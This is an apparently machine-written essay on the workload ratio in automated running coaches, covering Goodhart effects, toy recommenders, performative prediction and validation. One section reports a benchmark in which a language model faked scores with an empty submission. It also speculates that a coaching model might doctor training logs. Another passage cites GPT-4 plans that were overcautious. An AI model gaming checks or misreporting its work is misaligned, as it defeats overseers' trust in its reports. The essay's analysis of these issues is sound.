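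ChatGPT then suggested a schedule for the following week that added 3 km to one easy run, 2 km to another, and 2 km to the long run, 7 km in total. The runs in the original schedule added up to 29 km, excluding an interval session with no distance given, so the increase was up to 24%. It would be 28–35% of the 20–25 km that ChatGPT had just recommended. The long run grew 17%, from 12 to 14 km, which could count as a small single-session spike in the Garmin study's terms.

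Lee concludes that ChatGPT only imitated safety limits in conversation and that nothing enforced them. He proposes a separate layer of rules that the language model must follow, including caps on weekly load increases and warnings about hard sessions on consecutive days. He does not mention the workload ratio, but a cap on weekly increases is closely related to it. Limiting growth to 10% is the same as limiting the uncoupled ratio to 1.1 with a chronic window of one week.

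Such a cap is easy to build. The language model proposes a plan, and ordinary code adds up the distances and rejects or trims the plan if the total is too high. The limit applies whatever the user has typed, which is an advantage over stating it in a prompt. But the cap enforces its measure whether or not that measure predicts injury, and the trial of the 10% rule found no benefit for beginners.

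Lee's own training shows how much a coded limit could restrict a runner. He ran less than 10 km in his first week and about 200 km in August, an average of 45 km a week. If code had held him to increases of 10% a week, starting from 10 km, he would have run about 58 km in August. By race week his limit would have been about 24 km, barely more than the half marathon itself. He finished the race and reported a mild pinching feeling in his right hip along the way. His success does not show that the faster build-up was safe, since another runner might have got a stress fracture on the same schedule.

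The most important fact about Lee's risk may have been the five operations on his right knee, which he mentions in his acknowledgements. His opening instructions to ChatGPT gave his age, weight, height, exercise history, goal and availability, but not the operations. A cap on weekly load would have set the same limit for him as for any other beginner. Lee also recommends that a coach keep a permanent record of the athlete, including past injuries, and that record might have mattered more than the cap.

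### Products that disclose less

It is harder to establish whether other commercial coaches use the ratio. Runna is a popular running-plan app that the fitness company Strava bought in April 2025. According to *Is Runna AI?* (the5krunner, 2026), a sports technology blog article, Runna says that experienced coaches design its plans and an algorithm adapts them to each runner's progress, feedback and performance. The app also has a separate feature called Runna AI.

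Runna has not published how its algorithm works, so outsiders do not know which decisions follow fixed rules and which depend on patterns learned from runners' data. The algorithm may limit weekly load, the longest run, both or neither. Runners enter their ability, experience, race date and the number of days they can train. They also choose a training volume and difficulty, and can change both at any time. If there is a cap, users cannot tell whether it still applies after they raise those settings.

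Lee's survey of commercial tools also covers Strava and Samsung. Strava uses AI to comment on completed workouts and predict race times. Samsung's running coach estimates a runner's level from heart rate, pace and aerobic capacity, then recommends a plan. Lee does not mention a workload ratio in either product, but his descriptions are too brief to rule one out. A researcher could check by giving such an app two invented training logs that differ only in the last month's load and comparing the plans it returns.

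## What happens when software optimizes the ratio

A human coach can ignore the workload ratio in a week when they think it makes no sense. Software that plans training to keep the ratio within a range makes it a target, and a measure often becomes less useful once it is a target.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and describes four ways this can happen.

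Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus a random error, picking the option with the best score also tends to pick a lucky error. Suppose a recommender drafts 20 possible training weeks for a runner and chooses the one with the lowest predicted risk of injury. The true risks average 4%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, only a fifth of any predicted difference from 4% is real:

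0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

The chosen week might have a predicted risk of 2% but an expected risk of 3.6%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. To apply it, the developer needs to know how large the errors are.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes an athlete into conditions that the original data did not cover. A simple equation, such as a low-degree polynomial, can fit the observed range and fail outside it. The sweet spot curve is an example, since a marathon runner on 90 km a week is far outside the range of the rugby league players whose data were used for part of it. The body's response can also change outside the observed range. For example, more running may strengthen a bone only as long as the bone can repair the damage between runs.

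Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. If a footballer's ratio is high because he has won a regular place, software can lower it by shortening his Tuesday session, but he will face the same tackles in Saturday's match. Software can also manipulate the ratio directly. Suppose a runner averages 200 points of load a week and plans a week of 300, for an uncoupled ratio of 1.5. If the software had added 31 points of brisk walking to each of the previous three weeks, the ratio would be 1.3, but the runner's shins would be little better prepared for the extra running.

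Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. A footballer who wants to play on Saturday, and knows he could lose his place if his ratio is high, might rate a hard one-hour session 5 instead of 8. The club's software then records 300 units instead of 480. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss the "cobra effect", in which the incentive itself creates the bad behaviour. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. An app that awards a badge for reaching a weekly load gives a user with a sore shin a reason to run on Sunday evening.

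Goodhart effects differ from measurement error. A watch that overstates distance is wrong whether or not anybody acts on its reading, and a better sensor fixes the error, but Goodhart effects can occur even with perfect sensors. Mathematical coupling and the ratio's weak prediction of injury are not Goodhart effects either, because both were present before any software used the ratio to set training.

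Errors in a proxy can make a Goodhart effect much worse, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the case where a proxy equals the goal plus an error. The effect is weak if the errors follow a bell curve, but if extreme errors are common enough, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores, so the top-scoring options are worse than those scoring slightly lower. The workload ratio can become extreme after a very light month, so a club that rested the three players with the highest ratios each week might mostly rest people who had just got over an illness.

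### A toy recommender

Suppose a developer builds a recommender that raises weekly distance as fast as possible, as a proxy for fitness, while keeping the coupled ratio at or below 1.3, as a proxy for safety. The longest week it can prescribe is

next week = 1.3 × (total of the last three weeks) ÷ (4 − 1.3)

For a runner who has been covering 40 km a week, the limit is about 58 km. The recommender prescribes that distance, adds it to the log, and repeats the calculation. The table compares the result with that of a rule that adds 10% a week.

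| Week | Ratio held at 1.3 | Increase on previous week | 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 km | 44% | 44 km |
| 2 | 66 km | 15% | 48 km |
| 3 | 79 km | 19% | 53 km |
| 4 | 98 km | 24% | 59 km |
| 5 | 117 km | 20% | 64 km |
| 6 | 142 km | 21% | 71 km |
| 7 | 172 km | 21% | 78 km |

The growth settles at about 21% a week, which doubles the distance in less than four weeks. The ratio is 1.3 every week, so the plan stays in the sweet spot and would never set off an alarm at 1.5.

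This happens because the chronic load includes the training the recommender has just prescribed, so each heavy week raises the limit for the next one. The ratio limits how fast load can grow but not how large it can get. Steph Kessell, an Olympic marathon runner and Runna's head coach, said in Tom's Guide's *Runna just announced a new partnership* that her rivals at the Tokyo Games ran more than 100 miles (161 km) a week and that her own body could not manage it. The toy recommender's weekly distance passes 100 miles in seven weeks.

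The uncoupled ratio slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With a limit of 1.3, the first four weeks are 52, 57, 65 and 75 km, and growth settles at about 14% a week. The 10% rule doesn't cap weekly distance either, but the distance takes more than seven weeks to double.

No sensible coach would use the ratio like this. Hulin and Gabbett told users to consider the size of the chronic load as well, and a commercial product would presumably have an upper limit. But the developer would have to base that limit on something other than the ratio. A recommender that increased distance more gradually would avoid the problem only because its developer no longer had it maximize distance.

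### Bad weeks with a ratio of 1.0

Software can also prescribe a risky week while keeping the ratio well below its limit. If a runner who usually does four 10 km runs a week does one 10 km run and one 30 km run instead, the weekly total is still 40 km and the ratio stays at 1.0. But the 30 km run is three times the runner's longest in the past month, and single-session spikes of that size were linked to the highest injury rate in the Garmin cohort. A recommender that checked only weekly load could choose this week for someone who was free on just two days.

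Heart-rate load can hide a change of sport. A man who cycles for an hour four times a week at half his heart-rate reserve accumulates about 200 TRIMP points a week. If he replaces all four rides with runs at the same heart rate, his load stays at 200 and his ratio at 1.0. But at 160 steps a minute, he takes 38,400 running steps that week after a month with none. A coupled ratio calculated from running alone would be 4, the highest value possible. Separate ratios for each sport would show the change, but they would also make a runner who switched to cycling to rest a sore shin look undertrained.

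Planned rest causes the opposite error. Suppose the 40 km runner takes an easy week of 20 km. The coupled ratio at the end of that week is 20 ÷ 35 = 0.57. Software that used the sweet spot would label the runner as undertraining, even though the plan was sensible. To keep the ratio at 0.8, the runner would have had to run 30 km in the easy week.

Software that corrects the ratio after an easy week can permanently reduce a runner's training. If it aims for exactly 1.0, it sets each week's distance to the average of the previous three. After weeks of 40, 40 and 20 km, it prescribes 33, 31, 28 and 31 km, then stays at about 30 km a week. That is a quarter less than the original 40 km, even though the ratio has been on target every week since the easy one.

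### Reward hacking

The toy recommender's flaw is visible in one line of arithmetic, but a learned system can find flaws that its developer never noticed. Many such systems use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In machine learning, earning the reward without achieving the intended purpose is called reward hacking.

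*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, distinguishes several mechanisms that people call reward hacking. A system can tamper with the test software, tailor its answers to the test cases it can see, or neglect qualities that the reward leaves out. The survey warns against combining these into one rate. Neglect is the most likely problem in coaching, because injury, enjoyment and sleep are harder to measure than load.

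*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says the problem arises because developers compress complicated human values into something as small as a single score, and optimization exploits what the score leaves out. The ratio compresses a month of training into one number, so it can be 1.0 for both a routine week and a week with a 30 km run.

Some language models exploit scoring systems when they can. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as processing data files. The models could run code, and honest solutions were available. One task was to build a prediction model and report its accuracy. A language model read the checking program, found that it never opened the prediction model, and submitted an empty file with invented scores. In its written reasoning, the language model described this as producing a valid submission under time pressure.

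Exploit rates across the 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The highest rate (25 exploits in 180 tasks) came from a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. A related model with the same original training but less reinforcement learning afterwards had a rate of 0.6% (1 in 180). The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Closing obvious loopholes, such as by hiding the grader's files, cut the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved. Newer models have since replaced all 13.

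Language models can also go wrong without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that models scored well on the reward they could observe while doing worse on hidden safety objectives. A language model told to keep a runner's ratio between 0.8 and 1.3 would be in a similar position, with avoiding injury as the hidden objective. If it could also edit the training log, it might lower the ratio by filling in a missing session with a generous estimate. Neither study tested training plans, so these cases are hypothetical. They are a reason to test an automated coach for such behaviour, but they do not show how often it would occur.

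### A learned recommender for the gym

In *Personalized Recommender Systems for Gym Workouts*, Rosema, Torkamaan and Mansoury (2026) used reinforcement learning to build a recommender that plans a single gym session of eight exercises. In the simpler version, it chooses each exercise from a catalogue of 217. In the full version, it also chooses the sets, repetitions and weight, which gives 432,915 options at every step. Some of these are physically implausible, because weights go up to 120% of the user's estimated one-repetition maximum (the most they can lift once) and the minimum is two repetitions. The recommender has to learn from the reward to avoid these options.

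The recommender receives its reward only when the session is complete. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for qualities such as variety, fit with the user's routine and management of fatigue. The full version adds scores for the quality of the prescription and for persistence. Any score below a set threshold becomes a penalty of −0.5. Above the threshold, a better score for variety can offset a worse one for fatigue. The researchers do not name injury as a component.

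In one set of experiments, simulated users could skip exercises, and the recommender's reward depended on how much they completed:

final reward = (exercises completed ÷ 8) × weighted sum

A session rated 0.90 scores 0.675 if the user completes six of its eight exercises, so an easier session rated 0.70 scores higher if the user completes all eight. Rewarding completion is sensible, since a plan that nobody follows is useless. But completion is itself a proxy. A real user who stops after six exercises because of a sore shoulder would give the recommender a lower score than one who finishes despite the pain. Rosema and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing completion can come at the expense of fatigue or prescription quality.

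The users were all synthetic because almost no public data combine workouts, user characteristics and skipped exercises. Each user had an age, a weight, a goal, a level of experience and a capacity for work. The simulator made users more likely to skip an exercise as their accumulated work approached that capacity. The recommender had no direct access to the capacity, but updated its estimate whenever a user skipped an exercise.

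The table shows the average reward when the users' characteristics stayed the same. The hand-written rules chose exercises one at a time, while the search method compared whole sessions in advance.

| Task | Learned recommender | Hand-written rules | Search | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises only | 0.859 | 0.932 | 0.849 | 0.563 |
| Exercises only, with skipping | 0.794 | 0.883 | 0.799 | 0.475 |
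| Full prescription | 0.889 | 0.500 | 0.683 | 0.077 |
| Full prescription, with skipping | 0.821 | 0.483 | 0.623 | 0.115 |

The hand-written rules scored highest when the task was only to choose exercises, partly because they encoded many of the same qualities as the reward. When the task also included choosing sets, repetitions and weights, the learned recommender scored highest by a clear margin. The comparison is a fair test of optimization because every method was scored with the same formula.

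The recommender's good score is not evidence that it improves health or strength, because the researchers designed the formula by hand, trained the recommender to maximize it, and then scored the recommender with it. A recommender that exploited a loophole in the formula would also have scored well. Rosema and colleagues say that their simulator is suitable for comparing methods but not for claims of clinical validity, and they recommend a study with real users, whose training is also affected by pain, mood and crowded gyms. The ratio is meant to solve the problem of building up load over weeks, but the study did not test this because the recommender plans only one session at a time.

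### Advice changes the data

Even if a developer avoids these problems by training a recommender on real injuries, athletes who follow its advice will no longer train the way they did when the developer collected the data. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, a framework that *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) credits to Perdomo and colleagues. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), such predictions influence or cause the outcomes they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives traffic forecasts as an example. If drivers avoid a road because of a forecast jam, the jam may never form.

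At a hypothetical club, 120 injuries follow 1,000 weeks in which a player's planned ratio was above 1.5, a rate of 12%, compared with 4% in other weeks. The club starts to cut training whenever the software flags such a plan. If this works perfectly, only 40 injuries follow the next season's 1,000 flagged weeks. A developer then retrains the model on the new season's data and finds that flagged plans are no riskier than others. The new model stops flagging them, the coaches stop cutting training, and the injuries return.

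*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls this performative bias. Decision support software is often meant to prevent the outcomes it predicts, so the useful quantity is the risk an athlete would face without it. After a year of use, few athletes remain whose data can be used to estimate that risk. If a popular watch led most users to stay below 1.3, the remaining high ratios would come disproportionately from people who ignored the advice, and they may be fitter, more stubborn or more experienced than everyone else.

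Sport had a version of this bias before automated coaches. *The Load Management Paradox* (2026) concerns the healthy-worker survivor effect in injury models for the National Basketball Association. The term comes from workplace studies. People who get ill tend to leave their jobs, so those with the longest exposure to a hazard can look the healthiest. Similarly, basketball teams rest players who seem fragile, which can make heavy workloads look safe.

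A prediction can also cause the injury it predicts. If software flags a footballer as high risk and his coach removes all sprinting for a fortnight, he may tear a hamstring in his next match because he has not sprinted. The prediction will then seem correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a medical model can harm a group of patients in this way and still distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk patients.

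The paper also proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start using it, it has changed nothing. A model is well calibrated if events it predicts will happen 12% of the time do happen 12% of the time. If it predicts that 12% of flagged players will get injured, and 12% still do after a year of interventions, its predictions are accurate, but the interventions have not helped.

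Calibration after deployment also doesn't guarantee good advice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a developer can always find predictions that remain calibrated while influencing outcomes, but adds that these are not always desirable. Suppose a runner given a forecast of 4% trains steadily and has a 4% risk, but if given a forecast of 12%, panics, rests too much, loses fitness and ends up with a 12% risk. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the second leaves the runner worse off.

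### Reports of harm

The best-known reports of harm concern Runna, which had about two million monthly users in early 2026. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that physical therapists were seeing multiple Runna-related injuries a week, according to the5krunner's *Runna’s Loughborough review targets its injury-prone areas* (2026). Stress fractures, shin splints and Achilles tendon problems were among the most common. Runna responded by adding options to reduce the intensity of its plans.

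These reports are weak evidence that the app causes injuries. The knee surgeon Chinmay Gupte, in *Do running apps cause injuries?*, discusses two figures reported in *The Times*. A coach said that about one in five of her clients were former app users, and a physiotherapist said that about half of her new running clients were following app plans. Neither figure is compared with the share of all runners who use the app. If half of a city's runners use it, about half of its injured runners will too, even if the app has no effect. Gupte also notes that most of the critics were running coaches, who compete with the app, and that the well-known runner whose stress fracture started the debate blamed her own intensive training.

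Runners get injured so often that any popular app will have many injured users. *Is AI Injuring Runners?*, a first-person account by a Runna user, cites estimates that 40–50% of recreational runners are injured each year. At that rate, two million users would have 15,000 to 19,000 injuries a week even if the app caused none of them. The5krunner's *Runna* (2026) cites a study of people training for the Utrecht marathon and half marathon in which nine in ten reported an injury or illness within 16 weeks.

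Runna's evidence of safety is also weak. The company says its users' self-reported injury rate per 1,000 hours is 43% below a benchmark from a 2015 review. That review gives two rates, 17.8 for novices and 7.7 for recreational runners, and Runna has not said which it used. The5krunner calculates that the app's rate would be about 10.1 if Runna used the novice figure, or 4.4 if it used the recreational one. If the rate is 10.1 and most users are recreational runners, they are injured about 30% more often than the relevant benchmark. People who get hurt may also stop using the app and never report the injury.

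No published study has compared Runna users with similar runners on other plans. It is also not known whether Runna uses the workload ratio, so proof that the app harms runners would not show that the ratio is at fault. Kessell told Tom's Guide that the app advises runners who miss their pace targets to slow down, and may suggest a higher level to those who run more than planned. The second rule could harm enthusiastic beginners whose bones have not yet adapted to running.

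Google's measure is known to use the ratio, but most complaints about it concern confusing advice. In *Cardio Load algorithm*, a thread on the Fitbit user forum, JohnOH writes that at age 60 he was told he was "at risk of undertraining" and given a new target that would have required training nearly all day, although he had met or beaten his targets for at least the previous seven days. If he had been well above them for several weeks, his chronic load would have risen enough to make an ordinary week look low, but the cause is unclear from the thread. Another user, aged 65, wrote that she received her usual target after two hours of sleep, and neither user reported an injury.

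Rasmus Nielsen, who led the Garmin cohort study, told Aarhus University that millions of runners receive incorrect guidance from their watches every day. But his study did not record whether runners followed their watch's advice, so it cannot show how many injuries, if any, that advice caused. The evidence of harm from software that optimizes the ratio therefore consists of plausible mechanisms and anecdotes.

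### The case for imperfect software

Defenders of these products can point out that few rely on the ratio alone. Zucker explains in *Can Your Fitness Tracker Actually Predict an Injury?* that most wearables calculate a "readiness" score from sleep, workload and heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats). A user who has slept badly might get a lower target even if their ratio is 1.0. Physical therapists Zucker interviewed found trends in these data useful but did not trust a single score on its own.

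Adding signals helps only if they catch different mistakes. None of the three would detect the cyclist's sudden switch to running, because wearables do not measure the mechanical stress of a particular sport. Manheim and Garrabrant note that optimizing several metrics has similar effects to optimizing one. A recommender could meet both a sleep target and a ratio target and still prescribe a 30 km run.

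Users can also override the advice. Runna's users can change a plan's volume and difficulty, and the company told TechRadar that its "Not Feeling 100%" feature lets them adapt their training when they are ill or managing an ache. One user of the fitness tracker Whoop said in Nautilus' *The Pitfalls of AI Health Coaches* that she took its advice "with a grain of salt", and credited it with showing her that she was exercising too hard.

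But the people who most need to override a plan may be the least able to judge when to do so. The5krunner says that beginners often treat the app's output as authoritative, and *Is AI Injuring Runners?* gives a first-person account of placing "total trust" in it. Users can also raise the difficulty of a plan that was already hard enough. Gupte suggests keeping the next long run within about 10% of the longest in the past 30 days, whatever the plan prescribes. This matters most after a break, when the longest recent run may be much shorter than before. By 12 November 2026, Runna had addressed part of this problem by lengthening the return to training after users pause their plan for a holiday.

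A crude limit may also be better than none. If a runner planned to jump from 40 to 80 km a week, a coupled ratio of 1.3 would set a limit of 58 km, which is still a big increase but 22 km less than planned. Such limits would probably prevent some injuries, even though trials of the ratio and the 10% rule found no clear benefit. Most participants in those trials were probably not planning to double their training, so the trials provide little evidence about people who are.

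Caution also has drawbacks. Zucker (2026), in *Should AI Be Your Personal Trainer?*, notes that physical inactivity is a leading risk factor for death and that millions of people cannot get personal coaching. She cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4's exercise programmes often put excessive safety ahead of effective training. A reader of the5krunner's article complained that another running app, TrainAsOne, cut him back to 12-minute runs whenever he took a few days off, even though he had run 10 miles within the previous two weeks. A runner who gives up in frustration avoids running injuries but may lose the health benefits of exercise.

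An automated coach may therefore do more good than harm even if some of its limits are poorly chosen. Nobody has measured this, which would require counting both the people who stayed active because of the software and those who got hurt. The argument supports coaching software in general more than it supports the ratio. A developer could keep the low price, encouragement and flexible schedule while replacing a weekly ratio limit with a limit on single sessions or total distance.

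## What would validate an automated coach

To claim that an automated coach prevents injuries, a developer needs separate evidence that the watch measures training properly, that the resulting number is related to injury, and that people who follow the advice get hurt less often.

### Six tests

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the sensor with a laboratory instrument | The training load is accurate | Whether that load has anything to do with injury |
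| 2. Predict injuries in athletes the model has never seen | The proxy is related to injury, and predicted risks match actual ones | Whether a simpler measure would do as well |
| 3. Compare the proxy with a trivial baseline | The proxy adds information | Whether changing it prevents injuries |
| 4. Change the proxy for randomly chosen athletes | Changing it changes the number of injuries | Whether a product that uses it helps real users, who skip sessions and ignore advice |
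| 5. Give some athletes the whole coach and others a simple plan, at random | The coach beats the plan for people like those in the trial | Which part of the coach helped |
| 6. Keep measuring after release, by age, sex and injury history | The benefit lasts and reaches different groups | Whether the next version will do the same |

A developer can run the sensor, prediction and baseline tests fairly quickly, often on existing records. A proxy that fails any of them is not worth an expensive trial.

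An automated coach that relies on a worthless proxy could still do well in a trial, because reminders and regular rest days may help people whatever their workload ratio is. That would be fine for its users, but the developer would be wrong to credit the ratio, and giving it more weight in the next version could make the coach worse.

### Accuracy, calibration and a simple baseline

Sensors need testing in the conditions in which the coach will use them. Many coaches rely on heart rate variability to judge how well an athlete has recovered. An electrocardiogram times the heart's electrical signal, while a wrist sensor detects the pulse at the wrist. Schaffarczyk and Sperlich (2026) explain in *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training* that the two are not fully interchangeable, because the pulse's travel time varies and movement disturbs the signal. Wrist sensors may be good enough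 for resting measurements over several weeks, but that doesn't guarantee they are accurate during a sprint.

The prediction test should use athletes and seasons not used to build the model, and it should check calibration as well as ranking. Suppose a model predicts half the true injury risk for every runner, so that of 100 runners given a 10% risk for the next month, 20 get hurt. The model may still rank runners well, and the c-statistic cannot detect the error because halving every risk leaves their order unchanged. An automated coach that cuts training only when the predicted risk reaches 15% would then wait until the true risk was 30%.

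For the baseline, a developer could use acute load alone or divide it by a random number, as Impellizzeri and colleagues did with the Serie A data. For runners, an even simpler baseline is the question "Does anything hurt?", since the previous week's pain was the best predictor in the models of New York City Marathon runners. If a coach's sensors and neural network cannot predict better than that question, the developer should use the question instead.

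### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long experience with proxies that fail when someone acts on them. In a trial, they call a proxy a surrogate endpoint when it replaces the outcome patients care about, usually because that outcome is rare or takes years to appear. Blood pressure is a good surrogate because many trials have shown that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes.

Irregular heartbeats once looked as promising a target as the workload ratio. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra beats are more likely to die than people without them, and in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that the drug suppressed their extra beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients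 on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also provoke fatal heart rhythms.

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a strict criterion for a surrogate. Once a researcher knows a patient's value on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction of the outcome:

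P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The whole effect of the treatment must therefore pass through the surrogate. Extra heartbeats failed as a surrogate because the drugs also affected the outcome in another way. The workload ratio would fail if two training plans gave runners the same ratio but different numbers of injuries, which seems likely if one plan puts most of the week's distance into a single run.

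Prentice's criterion is hard to check. It requires a trial in which the treatment changed the outcome, and no trial of load management has clearly shown such an effect. It also requires measuring the proxy in both groups, but in the Norwegian youth football trial the comparison teams did not record their load. Even with complete data, comparing athletes with the same ratio would undo some of the randomization, because a player who reaches 1.5 against the software's advice may differ from one who reaches it without advice.

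Medical researchers also check across many trials whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. There are far too few trials of training load to do this.

### Ratings by coaches and athletes

Most evaluations of AI coaches rely on people's judgments of the advice. *Evaluation Strategies for Large Language Model-Based Models in Exercise and Health Coaching* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 80% of which used human ratings. It scored each study's rigour from 0 to 5, with one point each for a realistic setting, real user data, a validated questionnaire, a measure of agreement between raters, and a comparison with a baseline. The median was 2.5, and a study could score 5 even if nobody followed the coach's advice.

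One that did score 5 was *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory test of a chatbot built on GPT-4. The chatbot was designed to hold the opening conversation of a health-coaching programme using motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the coach draws out a person's own reasons to change. Sixteen people each had one conversation with it, and it could look up three months of their wearable data. Trained coders judged 93% of its behaviours to be consistent with the method or neutral, a better result than GPT-4 achieved without the special design. It used the wearable data less reliably, and sometimes gave advice without consulting them. Each conversation ended with a personal activity plan, and the study did not follow participants afterwards. The researchers prudently chose a single supervised session, partly because a language model can be unpredictable,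 but this meant that they could not measure whether anyone became more active.

Wachholz, Manno and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes*, asked six elite-sport coaches to compare two 12-week half-marathon plans for a beginner on paper. Nobody ran either plan. An experienced running coach wrote one, and ChatGPT 3.5, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, wrote the other. All six coaches thought the ChatGPT plan suited the beginner better, mostly because it was simpler. Four of them correctly identified it as the AI's work, but six people guessing at random would do at least that well about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence on whether coaches can tell the difference. In a survey, 119 recreational athletes also trusted the ChatGPT plan slightly more (3.73 against 3.36 out of 5).

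Athletes can be less willing than coaches to use automated training plans. In *The role of artificial intelligence in sports training*, 23 coaches and 36 athletes rated weekly plans that ChatGPT-4 had written for elite swimmers. About 65% of the coaches would have used the plans with minor changes, but only 28% of the athletes would.

### When the experts learned the same rule

Agreement between experts is good evidence when they formed their opinions independently, but coaches often did not. *A professional assessment of training plans for muscle hypertrophy and maximal strength* required its raters to have a degree in exercise science, and cites research that trainers with similar schooling largely share the same principles of exercise prescription. The swimming study lists as a strength that its raters all trained within the Italian system. Their shared training makes the ratings more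 consistent, but it also makes the raters more likely to share the same mistakes.

A simple model shows why more raters do not help. Suppose that

rating = true quality + shared error + individual error

and that a plan deserves a 2 out of 5 but contains a rule that every rater learned at university, which adds 2 points. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, six raters will give the plan an average of about 4, give or take 0.4. A million raters will give it 4.00. The individual errors cancel out, while the shared error stays the same size.

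Google has collected ratings on almost this scale. Patel and Thng report more than a million human annotations and over 100,000 hours of evaluation for Google's coach, by generalists and by experts in fields such as sport, sleep and cardiology. The evaluators consider the coach's safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization. Experts from different fields are less likely to share an error than 23 swimming coaches, and Google says it also takes the coach's real-world performance into account. But if most of the sports experts learned about the sweet spot, they would give higher ratings to advice to stay in it. The same could have happened with PH-LLM, since its experts may have read the same account of the ratio that the model was trained on.

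Textbooks and exams have the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence in sport* compared ChatGPT's strength programmes with sources that included the textbook of the National Strength and Conditioning Association, an American body that certifies coaches. Zhao, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training*, built expert opinion into the training of a fitness model called FitOne. The training rewards the model for matching the answer key on questions with a fixed answer, and for meeting domain experts' preferences on open-ended plans. The smaller version scored 78.5 on the association's certification exam, up from 69.6 for its base model. If the answer key or the experts' preferences include a contested rule, this training will teach the model to repeat it.

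Some researchers evaluate training plans without asking experts. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that plans are commonly scored by how much their wording overlaps with a reference text. One such score, BLEU-4, counts matching sequences of up to four words. Changing "10 km" to "30 km" in a long schedule would lower the score by almost nothing.

Expert ratings are still useful because experienced coaches will spot a plan that schedules hard sessions on consecutive days or ignores a reported stress fracture. A developer should fix such faults before any athlete follows the plan. For contested rules, the panel should include people who dispute them.

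### Trials of adaptive training

Lee's half-marathon preparation with ChatGPT does have a training outcome. At the start he could run about 2 km at 7:54 per kilometre, and nine weeks later he ran 21.1 km at about 6:30 per kilometre. His finishing time was roughly 2 hours 17 minutes, just outside his 2 hour 15 minute target. But a beginner who trains regularly for nine weeks will usually improve on any sensible plan, and there was no second runner for comparison.

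In *Individualized Endurance Training Based on Recovery and Training Status in Recreational Runners*, Nuuttila, Nummela and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 40 runners to a fixed or an adaptive programme and analysed the 30 who completed it adequately. After a three-week introduction, both groups spent six weeks building up distance and six weeks on intervals. Twice a week, a rule set the adaptive group's training based on overnight heart rate variability, ratings of fatigue and soreness, and running speed at a given heart rate. While the runners were building up distance, it lengthened their sessions by 5% of the original length, kept them the same, or cut them by 25%. The researchers did not tell the runners how the rule worked, so that nobody could manipulate it.

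The adaptive group improved its 10 km time by 6.2%, against 2.9% for the fixed group. For a 50-minute runner, that is about 3 minutes instead of 1.5. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, plus or minus about 2. An automated coach should have to produce this kind of result, but this one concerns speed. Injuries appear only as reasons for dropping out, two in the fixed group and one in the adaptive group.

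Other trials of training guided by heart rate variability have been less encouraging. *Heart Rate Variability-Guided Training for Enhancing Cardiac-Vagal Modulation* pooled such trials and estimated that guided training improved VO2max, the highest rate at which a person can use oxygen, by 0.13 standard deviations more than fixed programmes did (95% interval −0.12 to 0.39). An earlier review of six trials, *HRV-Based Training for Improving VO2max in Endurance Athletes*, was more favourable, reporting gains of 0.40 in the guided groups and 0.22 in the others. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the difference between those gains, about 0.19, is well inside the later review's interval.

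Schaffarczyk and Sperlich report that the later review found a larger advantage, 0.50 standard deviations (0.09 to 0.91), in heart rate variability, so training guided by this proxy improved the proxy more clearly than it improved fitness. They also note that heart rate variability responds to illness, alcohol and the menstrual cycle, and that a rise can accompany either better performance or excessive fatigue.

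Software can probably deliver such a programme without a trainer present. *Impact of heart rate variability-based exercise prescription* (Casanova-Lizón, Manresa-Rocamora and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 inactive adults who followed an app with 23 who trained with a personal trainer. Over 11 weeks, the app group completed an average of 23.3 of 33 sessions and the trainer group 24.5. Both groups got fitter, though the trainer group gained more strength. Both followed the same rule, so the trial does not test the rule itself. A third group did not exercise, but it is a poor baseline because its members had not wanted to join the programme.

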